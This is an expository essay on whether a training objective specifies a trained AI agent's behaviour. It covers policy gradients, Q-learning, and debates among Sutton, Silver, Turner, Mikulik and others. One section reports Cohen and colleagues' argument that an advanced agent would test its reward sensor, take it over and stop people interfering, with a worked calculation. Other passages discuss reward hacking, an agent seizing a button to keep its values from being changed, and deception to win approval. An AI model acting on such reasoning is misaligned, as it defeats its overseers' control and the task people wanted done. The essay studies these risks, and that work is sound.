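# What a Training Objective Specifies About the Behaviour of a Trained AI Agent

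## How a training objective changes a model

A training objective is the formula engineers use to score a machine-learning system while it learns. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score. Spam filters, chess programs and chatbots are all trained in some version of this way. People who build and study these systems often say that the objective "specifies" what the finished system does or wants. Whether this is true matters most for AI agents, which act over many steps in the physical world or with software tools. An agent's designers usually have a purpose in mind for it, which they express in the objective.

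A training objective can be a loss function or a reward function. A loss function measures the error on training examples, and training reduces it. A reward function scores what an agent does or brings about, and training increases that score. Training an office robot to put rubbish in a bin can use both.

### A robot and a bin

The robot needs a network that can tell rubbish from things people want to keep. The engineers collect photographs and label each one "rubbish" or "not rubbish". The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the learning algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss. This is supervised learning, and it works because the engineers already know the correct label for every photograph.

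Nobody has a list of correct movements for the robot, such as how far to turn left when a chair is in the way, so the engineers use reinforcement learning. They write a reward function that gives 1 for each item that lands in the bin and 0 for everything else. The robot tries different actions, and the algorithm makes the ones that led to reward more likely.

The policy is the mapping from what the robot observes to the probabilities of its actions, and in a modern system it is a neural network. The environment is everything that turns actions into consequences and new observations, including the floor, the furniture, the bin and the people who drop things. The grader is the device that works out the reward, perhaps a sensor in the lid of the bin. It can reward actions the engineers didn't intend to reward, since a lid sensor registers a stapler as readily as a sweet wrapper. The training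 distribution is the range of situations the robot meets while it learns, and how often it meets each one. In this example, the situations are forty carpeted offices, each with the bin beside the door.

Rewards add up over time, which complicates the choice of action. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a trash-collecting robot that must decide whether to search another room or return to its charger before the battery runs out. Returning to the charger earns no immediate reward, but the robot can't earn any later rewards with a flat battery. Policies are therefore compared by their expected total reward, and a policy is optimal in a given environment if no other policy has a higher expected total.

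Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal in two compatible ways. It "defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem", and it is also "the primary basis for altering the policy". The goal is part of the problem's specification, whereas altering the policy means changing a network one adjustment at a time. It is an open question how much of the specified goal ends up in the network.

### How a language model learns

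Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from both kinds of objective, in stages.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, at every position in a very large body of text. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The training algorithm lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens. The model learns a great deal about French grammar, chemistry and good manners, even though the formula has no term for them, because the text is full of them and knowing them makes the next token easier to predict. The resulting system continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the style of an exam paper.

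Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data. Developers typically gather conversations in which an assistant responds well, then train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before. Although only the data has changed, a model that used to continue a question as if it were part of an exam paper now answers it. This suggests that the loss formula alone does not determine the model's behaviour.

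Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For matters of taste, the grader is often a second model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can be an answer key or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Training with graders like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The grader can also be a language model with a written marking scheme.

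The terms used for the robot also apply to a language model. The policy is the model itself, and an action is a token or a whole response. The environment is the prompt plus, for an agent, the files it edits, the web pages it opens and the tests it runs. Unlike a robot that starts with random weights, a language model is already pretrained when reinforcement learning begins, so its first attempts are mostly sensible sentences and plausible code. This matters because the algorithm can reward only what the model writes, and what it writes at the start comes from the earlier training stages.

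### One update, with numbers

Most reinforcement learning of language models descends from policy-gradient methods. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented a family of these methods called REINFORCE and showed that their weight adjustments follow the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The smallest case has two actions and can be worked out by hand.

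The robot is looking at a sweet wrapper. Action A is to drop the wrapper in the bin, for a reward of 1. Action B is something else, whose reward can wait. The policy holds one raw score, called a logit, for each action, and converts the logits a and b into probabilities like this:

p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The robot samples an action according to these probabilities and collects its reward. The algorithm then changes the logits by a rule with two halves:

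- sampled action: add step size × reward × (1 − its probability)
- other action: subtract step size × reward × its probability

Each of these factors is the slope of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to one logit. Raising the log-probability makes the action more likely next time, and the reward sets the size of the update.

Let the step size be 1 and let the robot sample A. The logit of A rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.5. The logit of B falls by 1 × 1 × 0.5, to −0.5. The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. If the robot samples A again, the logits change less, because A was already likely. They move to about 0.77 and −0.77, and the probability of A rises to about 0.82.

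Now suppose B opens a cupboard and a hundred empty cans fall into the bin, so B's reward is 100. The calculation above does not change, because it does not include B's reward.

| What the robot samples first | Reward of B | New logits (A, B) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 |
| A | 100 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 |
| B | 100 | −50, 50 | practically 0 |

The logit of B falls by the same amount in both of the upper rows, so the action worth a hundred times more becomes less likely. In the bottom row, the robot happens to draw B once, and that single draw nearly determines its policy. The last two rows have the same reward function and differ only in which actions the robot happened to draw.

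This is consistent with Williams's result, which concerns the average over possible draws. On average the update here strongly favours B, but an actual robot gets only one sequence of draws. The chance that its first three are all A is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.82, or about 30%. With only two actions, the robot will probably find the cupboard before long, but a language model has so many possible responses that it may never produce a particular rewarded one. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand attempts, and its reward cannot affect training until it appears.

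Practical systems often subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, so that better-than-average responses become more likely and worse ones less likely. If every response in the group passes, or every one fails, each reward equals the average and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt. More consequentially, a real network computes all its logits from shared weights, whereas the toy case stores a separate logit for each situation. An update on wrappers in one office therefore also shifts what the robot does with newspapers in another. How it shifts depends on how the network already represents wrappers and newspapers, and a reward of 1 contains no information about that.

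### Three questions inside the word "specify"

The claim that a reward function specifies an agent's behaviour could mean that it determines which behaviour scores best, which behaviour training produces, or what the trained system pursues. People often confuse these meanings. Sutton and Barto give a related warning that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and a class of methods for solving it, and that failing to keep the two apart "is the source of many confusions".

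The formula and the environment determine which behaviour scores best, whether or not any training takes place. That behaviour can be unwelcome. For example, if an agent earns 1 point for each item that lands in the bin, with no limit on repeats, the best policy may well be to tip the bin out on the carpet and refill it all day. Several policies can also tie for the best score, in which case the formula does not rank one above another.

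The behaviour that training produces also depends on the learning algorithm. Sutton and Barto demonstrated this with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions that gave noisy rewards around fixed averages unknown to the learner. A "greedy" learner kept a running average of the rewards from each action and always took the action with the highest average. After 1,000 steps its reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. It had found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the first tries of the best action had given low rewards, and the learner never went back to it.

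A second learner picked at random 10% of the time and did better in the long run, but it never chose the best action more than 91% of the time. It could choose the best action deliberately 90% of the time, and one in ten of its random picks also landed on that action, which added the other 1%. This limit comes from a setting of the algorithm, so changing the rewards would not raise it. Sutton and Barto also tried a greedy learner whose initial estimates were far too high, at 5 for every action. Each action returned less than estimated, so the learner tried them all several times, and it eventually beat a learner that started from realistic estimates and explored at random 10% of the time. These systems are tiny, and the one-third figure can't be used as an estimate for language models. The results do show that different learners can behave differently under the same rewards.

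What the trained system pursues is a further question, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. If a robot is trained in forty offices where the bin is always beside the door, it earns the same reward whether it has learned to take rubbish to the bin or to the door. The difference shows only in a new office where the bin is somewhere else, such as under the window. There, a robot that has learned to take rubbish to the door will leave it at the door. Some trained systems may not pursue anything in any useful sense, and for them this question has no answer, although the other two questions still do.

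### Specifying a result and triggering a process

A thermostat brings a room close to whatever temperature you set, on mild days and cold ones, up to the limit of the heater. Pressing a doorbell starts a tune, but the chime box determines which tune plays, however hard you press.

A signal specifies a result to the extent that changing the signal changes the result to match, while changing other things leaves the result the same, as with a thermostat setting and the temperature of a room. A signal triggers a process when it starts the process but something else determines the content, as a doorbell button starts a tune stored in the chime box. Specification is a matter of degree, and most real cases fall somewhere between the thermostat and the doorbell.

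Woodward, in *Causation in biology* (2010), distinguishes the specificity of a causal relationship from its stability. Specificity is how finely changes in the cause control changes in the effect, and stability is whether the relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. A thermostat setting's effect on temperature is both specific and stable. Pressing a doorbell button is a fairly stable way to make a noise, but the button has only two states, so it can convey at most one bit of information about which noise to make.

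A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, while the response may run to thousands of tokens. This doesn't prove that the reward is a trigger, because training runs over a great many attempts, and together their bits can specify a behaviour rather precisely. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The definition suggests a two-part experiment for training. The experimenter first retrains the robot with a reward for items in the recycling crate instead of the bin. If the new robot goes to the crate, that is evidence that the objective specifies the behaviour. The experimenter then keeps the reward fixed and changes something else, such as the starting network, the algorithm, the layout of the offices or, for a language model, the wording of the training prompts. If the behaviour stays the same, that is further evidence. If it changes, part of the behaviour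 came from whatever the experimenter changed.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, draws a related distinction that shares a term with the one above. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming that make the cursor follow the mouse are structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with a thermostat. His trigger is the drop in room temperature, and his structuring cause is whoever wired the device to a heater instead of a washing machine. His example is easy to confuse with the earlier example of specifying, the setting on the thermostat's dial, but that setting is neither his trigger nor his structuring cause.

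In Dretske's terms, the user's prompt is the triggering cause of a deployed language model's response, and training is part of what structured the model to respond as it does. That leaves open whether the objective specified the structure or only set off the process that built it. Ludwig observes that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of the arrangement it produces.

There are four current views of what an objective does. The first is that the objective specifies the trained agent's goal. This view draws on the "reward hypothesis", which the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) quote as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising expected total reward. The second is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, as in the two-action update, and doesn't specify a goal. The third, more agnostic view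 is that many different goals fit the objective equally well on the training distribution, so something else must select among them. The fourth is that training mostly brings out abilities and dispositions the model already has. Pretraining has made this view much more plausible than it once was.

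## The view that the objective states the agent's goal

If a reward function states an agent's goal, then designing the agent mostly means writing the function well. A well-trained agent will pursue whatever the function rewards, and when it does something unwelcome, the mistake is probably in the function. Some of the people who built modern reinforcement learning hold roughly this view, and they can cite theorems and some famous game-playing programs in support.

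### What counts as a goal

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a wording in which the reward is "a received scalar signal", a single number that the agent receives repeatedly. Suppose the trash-collecting office robot from the textbook Sutton co-wrote should clear rubbish quickly without bumping into people. The engineers can give it 1 point per item and take away 20 per collision. The total then determines the trade-off between speed and safety, because one collision cancels the points for 20 items.

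The reward hypothesis is about what goals are, so someone could accept it completely and still doubt that a robot trained on a given reward ends up with the corresponding goal. Whether the hypothesis holds for every goal is a mathematical question, and the conditions under which it holds are known. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

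Sutton also uses a fairly modest definition of "having a goal". Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a note in which Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand what it does. By this standard, a chess program that beats everybody has the goal of winning, whatever is going on inside it. This definition makes the view easier to defend, but it leaves the goal undecided when two descriptions predict the same behaviour, as they do for a robot that has only ever seen bins beside doors.

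### How much a simple reward can demand

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded for keeping its hunger down needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness benefits from understanding language, because following a conversation helps it predict the next mess, and from social skills, because it can persuade small children to make less mess.

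The best evidence for this view is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Go researchers had previously treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned all of these skills as an integrated whole, and it found new opening sequences.

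The paper contains a hypothesis and a conjecture. The hypothesis is that reward-maximising behaviour in a rich environment will exhibit the abilities of intelligence. This is nearly true by definition, since whatever maximises reward must have the abilities needed to do so. The conjecture is that real learning agents will acquire those abilities in practice, which needs more support. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that the result depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases.

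Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that its defenders repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. That seems fair to the hypothesis but a bit harsh on the conjecture, which could turn out to be false and which AlphaZero supports for board games. Language has been a harder case. Silver and colleagues acknowledged the success of next-word prediction but doubted that it would be enough for the full range of ways people use language to get things done. Large language models have since learned much of language from prediction alone, so reward wasn't necessary for that part, though it might still have been enough.

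Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, quarry stone, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. They conclude that intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. But if rewards for pebbles and for clean kitchens both lead to perception and language, the choice between them does little to determine those abilities, and the environment does much more. The two agents would still use the abilities for different ends. The view is most plausible as the claim that the reward specifies the end while the environment largely determines the means.

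### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want such rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake, whereas somebody who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides what they call a grounded reward. An agent that learns from the expert's scores can't discover a recipe that the expert fails to appreciate.

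They also propose a way to point such an agent at a user's goal. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Training adjusts this network to increase the user's satisfaction, while the agent learns to maximise the reward it outputs.

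Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to fix many bad rewards. If an agent is making too many paperclips, signs of human concern can change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their scheme relies on a change in reward changing what the agent pursues, and on people noticing the paperclips in time.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

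For some learning methods, mathematicians have proved that the reward does work like a dial. The simplest is value iteration, which applies when the engineers already know the rewards and the probabilities of every outcome. It keeps a number V(s) for each state s, an estimate of the future reward available from there, and replaces it over and over:

V(s) ← the largest value, over actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

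Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If γ is 0.9, then after fifty sweeps the largest error is at most about 0.5% of its starting size.

Q-learning does the same job by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. After each action, it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

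Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (best entry for the next state) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose an entry is 0, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 2, γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the entry moves half of the way there, to 1.4.

With a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards and fixed rules, the entries converge with probability 1 to the true values, on these conditions:

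- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
- Each pair has its own entry in the table, or something equivalent.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on will do.

An agent that then picks the action with the highest entry follows an optimal policy. Under these conditions, the objective specifies the behaviour about as fully as possible. The final table depends on the reward but not on the starting entries or the order of events. The greedy learner in Sutton and Barto's experiment got stuck because it violated the first condition when it stopped trying actions that had early poor results.

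Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that real agents don't explore that way. An agent could not try every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of only twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A capable agent's exploration also depends on what it already wants. A robot that has come to value tidy offices might foresee that playing with the sensor in the bin would turn it into a robot that plays with sensors, and so leave the sensor alone, much as a person might avoid a drug because they expect to enjoy it. The table condition also fails, because a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Q-learning with a network has no general guarantee of convergence, and its estimates can grow without limit.

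### Agents that plan

The reply is that an agent with a model of the world can estimate an action's value without trying it. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that predicts how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's heart rate and sleep, and compares the two before recommending either. A Q-learning table has no information about an untried action, whereas a model can generalise to it, though the prediction may be wrong.

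Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, uses AlphaZero to argue that the objective states the agent's goal. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search. It follows possible lines of play, has a neural network estimate how good the resulting positions are, and uses those estimates to evaluate the move under consideration. Where a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result. Given enough time, the search would cover the entire game, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. Branwen therefore regards the network as a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the search some work. He also notes that such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take risks when they are behind. This makes sense for a system that maximises its chance of winning, since its reward ignores the margin, but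 much less sense for one that has simply learned to value capturing pieces.

Turner answers that AlphaZero's strength depends more on the network's learned estimates than on searching on the reward itself, and these estimates may favour something that merely went along with winning in the past. He would agree that reward was the target if the strength came mainly from searching on the reward directly. The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow and depends on how much the system searches. A complete search of Go is as infeasible as endless exploration, but the sacrifices suggest that even a partial search corrects many of the network's habits. Branwen's argument seems stronger for planners that know the exact rules.

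Branwen also argues that an algorithm that contains no planning, such as REINFORCE, can produce a network that itself adapts to reward. Suppose that only the left of two levers gives a reward, and a network without memory learns to pull it. If somebody swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until more training changes its behaviour. But a network that sees its own recent rewards, and is trained where the levers swap from time to time, can learn to switch to the right lever after a few unrewarded pulls on the left, with no further change to its weights. Branwen concedes that a one-line rule for counting recent rewards could do the same, so quick switching doesn't prove that a network plans. It does show that we can infer little about what a trained network can do from the absence of planning in its training algorithm.

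### The sensor and the bin

AlphaZero's engineers gave its search the rules of the game, including what counts as a win. A robot in an office has to learn what its reward depends on, and it could learn that this is the reward signal itself rather than the task the signal is meant to measure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover this and take control of the signal.

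The office robot's reward comes from the sensor in the lid of the bin. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has seen during training: that reward depends on rubbish in the bin, and that it depends on the sensor's signal. The robot can test them by waving an arm past the sensor. If reward arrives while the bin is empty, the rubbish hypothesis is wrong. No such test can disprove the sensor hypothesis, because every reward the robot receives comes through the sensor. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate the message from what it refers to.

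The robot has reason to run the test even if it thinks the sensor hypothesis is very unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 minutes left and earns 0.6 points a minute by collecting rubbish. Waving would earn 1 point a minute if the sensor hypothesis is right and nothing if it is wrong. Without a test, the robot earns 600 points. With a one-minute test, it earns 1,000 if the hypothesis is right, and 599.4 if it is wrong and the robot goes back to work. The test therefore raises the robot's expected score as long as it gives the hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. After a successful test, the best plan is to keep the signal coming and stop anyone from interfering with it, including the people who want their offices cleaned. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

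That conclusion rests on six assumptions, which today's language models meet to very different degrees.

| Assumption | Do current language models meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Largely, in text and software |
| It understands the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts rationally on them | Partly; coding agents run tests to settle a question, but not always sensibly |
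| It has no strong inductive bias against the sensor hypothesis | Unknown; pretraining text is full of people who care about the task itself, and also of people who cheat |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Sometimes in training; rarely in use, when there is usually no reward to observe |
| Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of intervening | Probably, for agents with a command line and internet access |
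| It can beat a less capable opponent wherever winning is possible | In some contests; unsettled against people who can switch it off |

The third assumption is the most questionable. In the example, a robot that assigned the sensor hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand would never run the test, and nobody knows how to determine the corresponding probability for a language model.

The table also leaves out a difference between the agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse and most language models trained with reinforcement learning. Their agent observes its reward, learns what the reward depends on, and plans to get more. Most language models do not receive the reward as an input during this training, and the reward only sets the size of the weight updates. Nothing in the standard method makes the finished model predict reward and search for actions that would raise it. A model might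 learn to do so anyway, as the lever example suggests, but researchers have to establish that by experiment.

### Critics who expect the objective to work

Many of the most pessimistic writers on reward design agree with Silver and Sutton that a reward function states the agent's goal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems always work with somewhat wrong objectives. They note that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign and that engineers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that when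 much more capable systems pursue a fixed objective about outcomes, the result tends to be catastrophic.

All of these critics fear a wrong objective because they expect the agent to pursue it competently. Silver and Sutton would answer that their reward function isn't fixed, since the user's feedback keeps correcting it. But that feedback also arrives through some channel, such as a satisfaction button. If an agent learns what its reward depends on, the same question could arise about the button as arose about the robot's sensor. Turner's objection is more basic, because he doubts that training generally produces an agent that pursues its reward at all. If he is right, a badly written reward function can still do harm, but we can't predict the harm just by working out which behaviour would score highest.

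## The view that reward reinforces behaviour and states no goal

Turner set out his doubts in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thinks engineers tend to read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, when its job in training is to change the network. He makes three claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent pursues. This is a point of logic.
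- In realistic settings, a reward function doesn't represent a goal. This is a claim about how training works.
- Trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. This is a prediction, and experiments could show that it is false.

Turner uses the term "reward optimiser" fairly strictly, for an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. An office robot of this kind would trip the sensor in an empty bin rather than fill a bin whose sensor is dead. It could count as a reward optimiser even if nothing inside it explicitly represented reward.

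In 2023 he added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward signal, but he doubts that any real system becomes more like AIXI as training continues.

### Reward as a multiplier

For a whole network, the two-action update worked out earlier becomes:

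change in weights = step size × reward × slope of log p(action)

Each weight has its own slope, and the reward is a single number that multiplies all of them. The reward scales the update, and a negative reward reverses it, but the reward doesn't determine how the update is divided among the weights. That depends on the slopes, which depend on what the network was computing when it acted.

A robot with only three weights is enough to show this. It gives the action "put it in the bin" a score z:

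z = w₁ × (rubbish in view) + w₂ × (blue wall in view) + w₃ × (reward expected)

Each feature in brackets is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The alternative action always scores 0, so the probability of using the bin is p = e^z / (e^z + 1). When the robot uses the bin, the usual update adds step size × reward × (1 − p) to the weight of every active feature and leaves the other weights unchanged.

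The weights start at 0 and the step size is 1. The robot sees a wrapper in a room with a blue wall, expects no reward, drops the wrapper in the bin and earns 1 point. The rubbish weight and the blue-wall weight both rise to 0.5. The weight on expected reward stays at 0, and would have stayed there even if the robot had earned 100 points.

Turner gives the example of going out for pizza. You take a bite, the taste releases reward in your brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Those might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, or that you should eat the slice in front of you. The brain strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having such thoughts. Turner accepts that a person who kept thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could gradually come to care about reward itself, although the thoughts about shops and slices would grow stronger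 too.

He first wrote that reward strengthens computations the network already has, but he corrected this a few months later. Training adjusts a deep network's features as well as the weights on them, so it can build features the network lacked at the start. This doesn't change the role of the multiplier, but it weakens the argument a little, because an agent that starts without any notion of reward might still acquire one.

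### The robot and the button

To avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward", Turner suggests the term "cognition-updater". In one example, a person trains the robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then want to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its computations about rubbish, and none of those lead it to press buttons.

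This depends on what happened earlier. If the robot bumps the button while exploring, the update makes another bump more likely, whatever the robot was computing at the time. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. This is sensible, but it means the outcome depends partly on where people put the button.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might take the button anyway, to stop people from changing what it values. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward, though people would lose control of the button in either case.

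### What selection for reward selects

Turner rejects the natural objection that training keeps whatever scores well and so should eventually produce systems that aim at the score. He answers that the same reasoning would imply that people aim at leaving descendants, since evolution selected humans for that, yet most people don't. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as hard for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward.

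The three-weight robot shows the effect. After its first reward, it uses the bin with probability 0.73 when it sees rubbish in a blue room. The probability is 0.62 when it sees rubbish in a white room, and also 0.62 in a blue room with no rubbish, where it has nothing to put in the bin.

However, this answer works only while reward coincides with the things that usually accompany it. Suppose the sensor in the lid misses black objects, which make up 5 of every 100 pieces of rubbish. A robot that tidies everything scores 95 points per 100 items, while one that aims at the sensor's signal skips the black objects, spends the time on other items, and scores up to 100. The updates then favour the second robot. Real graders have many such gaps, so a system that understands its grader well will often outscore one that just does the task.

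Turner would reply that by the time the robot could work out what the sensor misses, its tidying habits might be so strong that it never tries anything else. This is plausible for a drastic step such as taking over the sensor, but less convincing for skipping a black sock. The robot will sometimes skip one by accident, which leaves it more time for items that earn reward.

Still, the robot that skips black socks may simply have learned to tidy things that aren't black, without any notion of reward. A narrow exception like this can cover one gap in one grader. But with thousands of tasks and many different graders, the list of exceptions gets long, and a general habit of working out what the grader detects starts to look simpler. Turner's argument therefore seems to apply better to a robot with one job than to a language model trained on tasks ranging from algebra to web design.

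### An earlier version

Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) made much of the same case three years earlier, as an informal introduction to a longer paper he wrote with colleagues. He distinguishes being optimised from optimising. A manufacturer can highly optimise a bottle cap, but the cap still isn't trying to do anything. So we can't infer whether a policy has a goal, or what that goal is, just from knowing that engineers optimised it for reward.

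He imagines an agent trained to find the exit in a set of mazes where the exit door is always red. The engineers then stop training and put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects. It might still find the doors. It might break down and walk into walls. Or it might competently find a red object in every maze, which would suggest it has a goal the engineers never chose. The reward during training was the same in all three cases.

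Mikulik also argues that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, and nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. This goes too far, because people pursue a good posthumous reputation, which they will never observe. A system needs an internal representation of what it pursues, and a policy could have one of reward. Mikulik partly allows for this when he writes that, at best, the learned objective would represent the reward accurately.

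His conclusion is more cautious than Turner's. He argues that a trained policy does not automatically pursue its reward, and he leaves open whether such policies have goals at all. To find out, researchers could infer goals from a system's decisions or examine its internal algorithm. He prefers the second approach, although the tools for it were poor in 2019.

### Training as selective breeding

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of Turner's essay more simply. People often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Ringer instead compares it to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, even though "No dog ever gets given a biscuit."

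He suggests that if the model were conscious, training would be like waking up with no memories, acting for a while, passing out, and waking again with a slightly altered mind. The reward would be applied while the model was unconscious.

Ringer uses this view to revise a familiar argument about deception. The argument is that people reward a model when they approve of its answers, people can be fooled, and so the model will fool them to get more reward. Ringer separates two dangers. The first is that people may approve of an answer they would have rejected had they known more, and training then makes such answers more likely, whether or not the model has goals. The second arises only if training produces a model with an internal goal that closely tracks approval. That model could deceive people to achieve its goal.

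The comparison with breeding is misleading in one respect, because a breeder chooses among many animals, whereas gradient methods usually adjust a single network in small steps. Training can therefore fail to find a policy with an excellent score if the networks close to it score badly. For example, a manoeuvre that gets a high reward when done perfectly but wrecks the robot when done slightly wrong is hard to learn gradually.

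The biscuit comparison is also stronger than Ringer allows. The dog eats the biscuit, but the taste sets off a chemical signal that changes the dog's brain, which is quite like a weight update. The comparison can also explain the red-door failure. If you give a dog biscuits for touching the right answer to a sum, and the answer always happens to be six, the dog may learn to touch the six. The problem comes from the choice of examples, whether we think of training as selection or as incentive.

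Some models do have access to the reward or a prediction of it. Some systems take a reward figure directly as an input. Many policy-gradient systems train a second component, called a critic, to predict future reward, and engineers often build the critic and the policy on shared layers. Those layers then contain something like the three-weight robot's "reward expected" feature, and the policy can use it. This doesn't apply to methods that use a group average as the baseline, because they don't need a critic.

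In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Branwen uses an example with two levers to show what a policy can do with rewards it observes, and explains how many failed pulls should make a network switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one never does, and there is a 1% chance before each pull that somebody swaps them. A failure is five times as likely after a swap as before one. One or two failures are probably bad luck, but after three in a row a swap is the likelier explanation, so the network should change levers. Branwen thinks such a network has learned an algorithm whose target is reward.

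### Whose optimisation target?

A training run has at least three candidates for "the optimization target", although Turner's title implies there is only one. The researchers who design a learning algorithm want it to score well, use little compute and work on many kinds of task. The algorithm adjusts weights in the direction that raises expected reward, so reward is its target in the ordinary sense. The policy may be aiming at reward, at something else such as rubbish or doors, or at nothing. Turner's arguments are about the policy, and his title is wrong as a statement about the algorithm.

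Silver and colleagues conjecture that maximising reward can produce intelligent behaviour in practice. This could be true even if no trained policy ever aimed at reward. Turner, who had disputed their paper, later acknowledged that he had misread part of it, though he still disagreed with some of it.

Other critics think the disagreement is mostly about words. Two engineers can agree on every step of the update and still disagree about whether to call the reward an "objective", and no measurement would settle it. Turner replies that the word leads people to predict the wrong behaviour. That is a fair reason to use the word carefully, but it adds nothing to the account of how training works.

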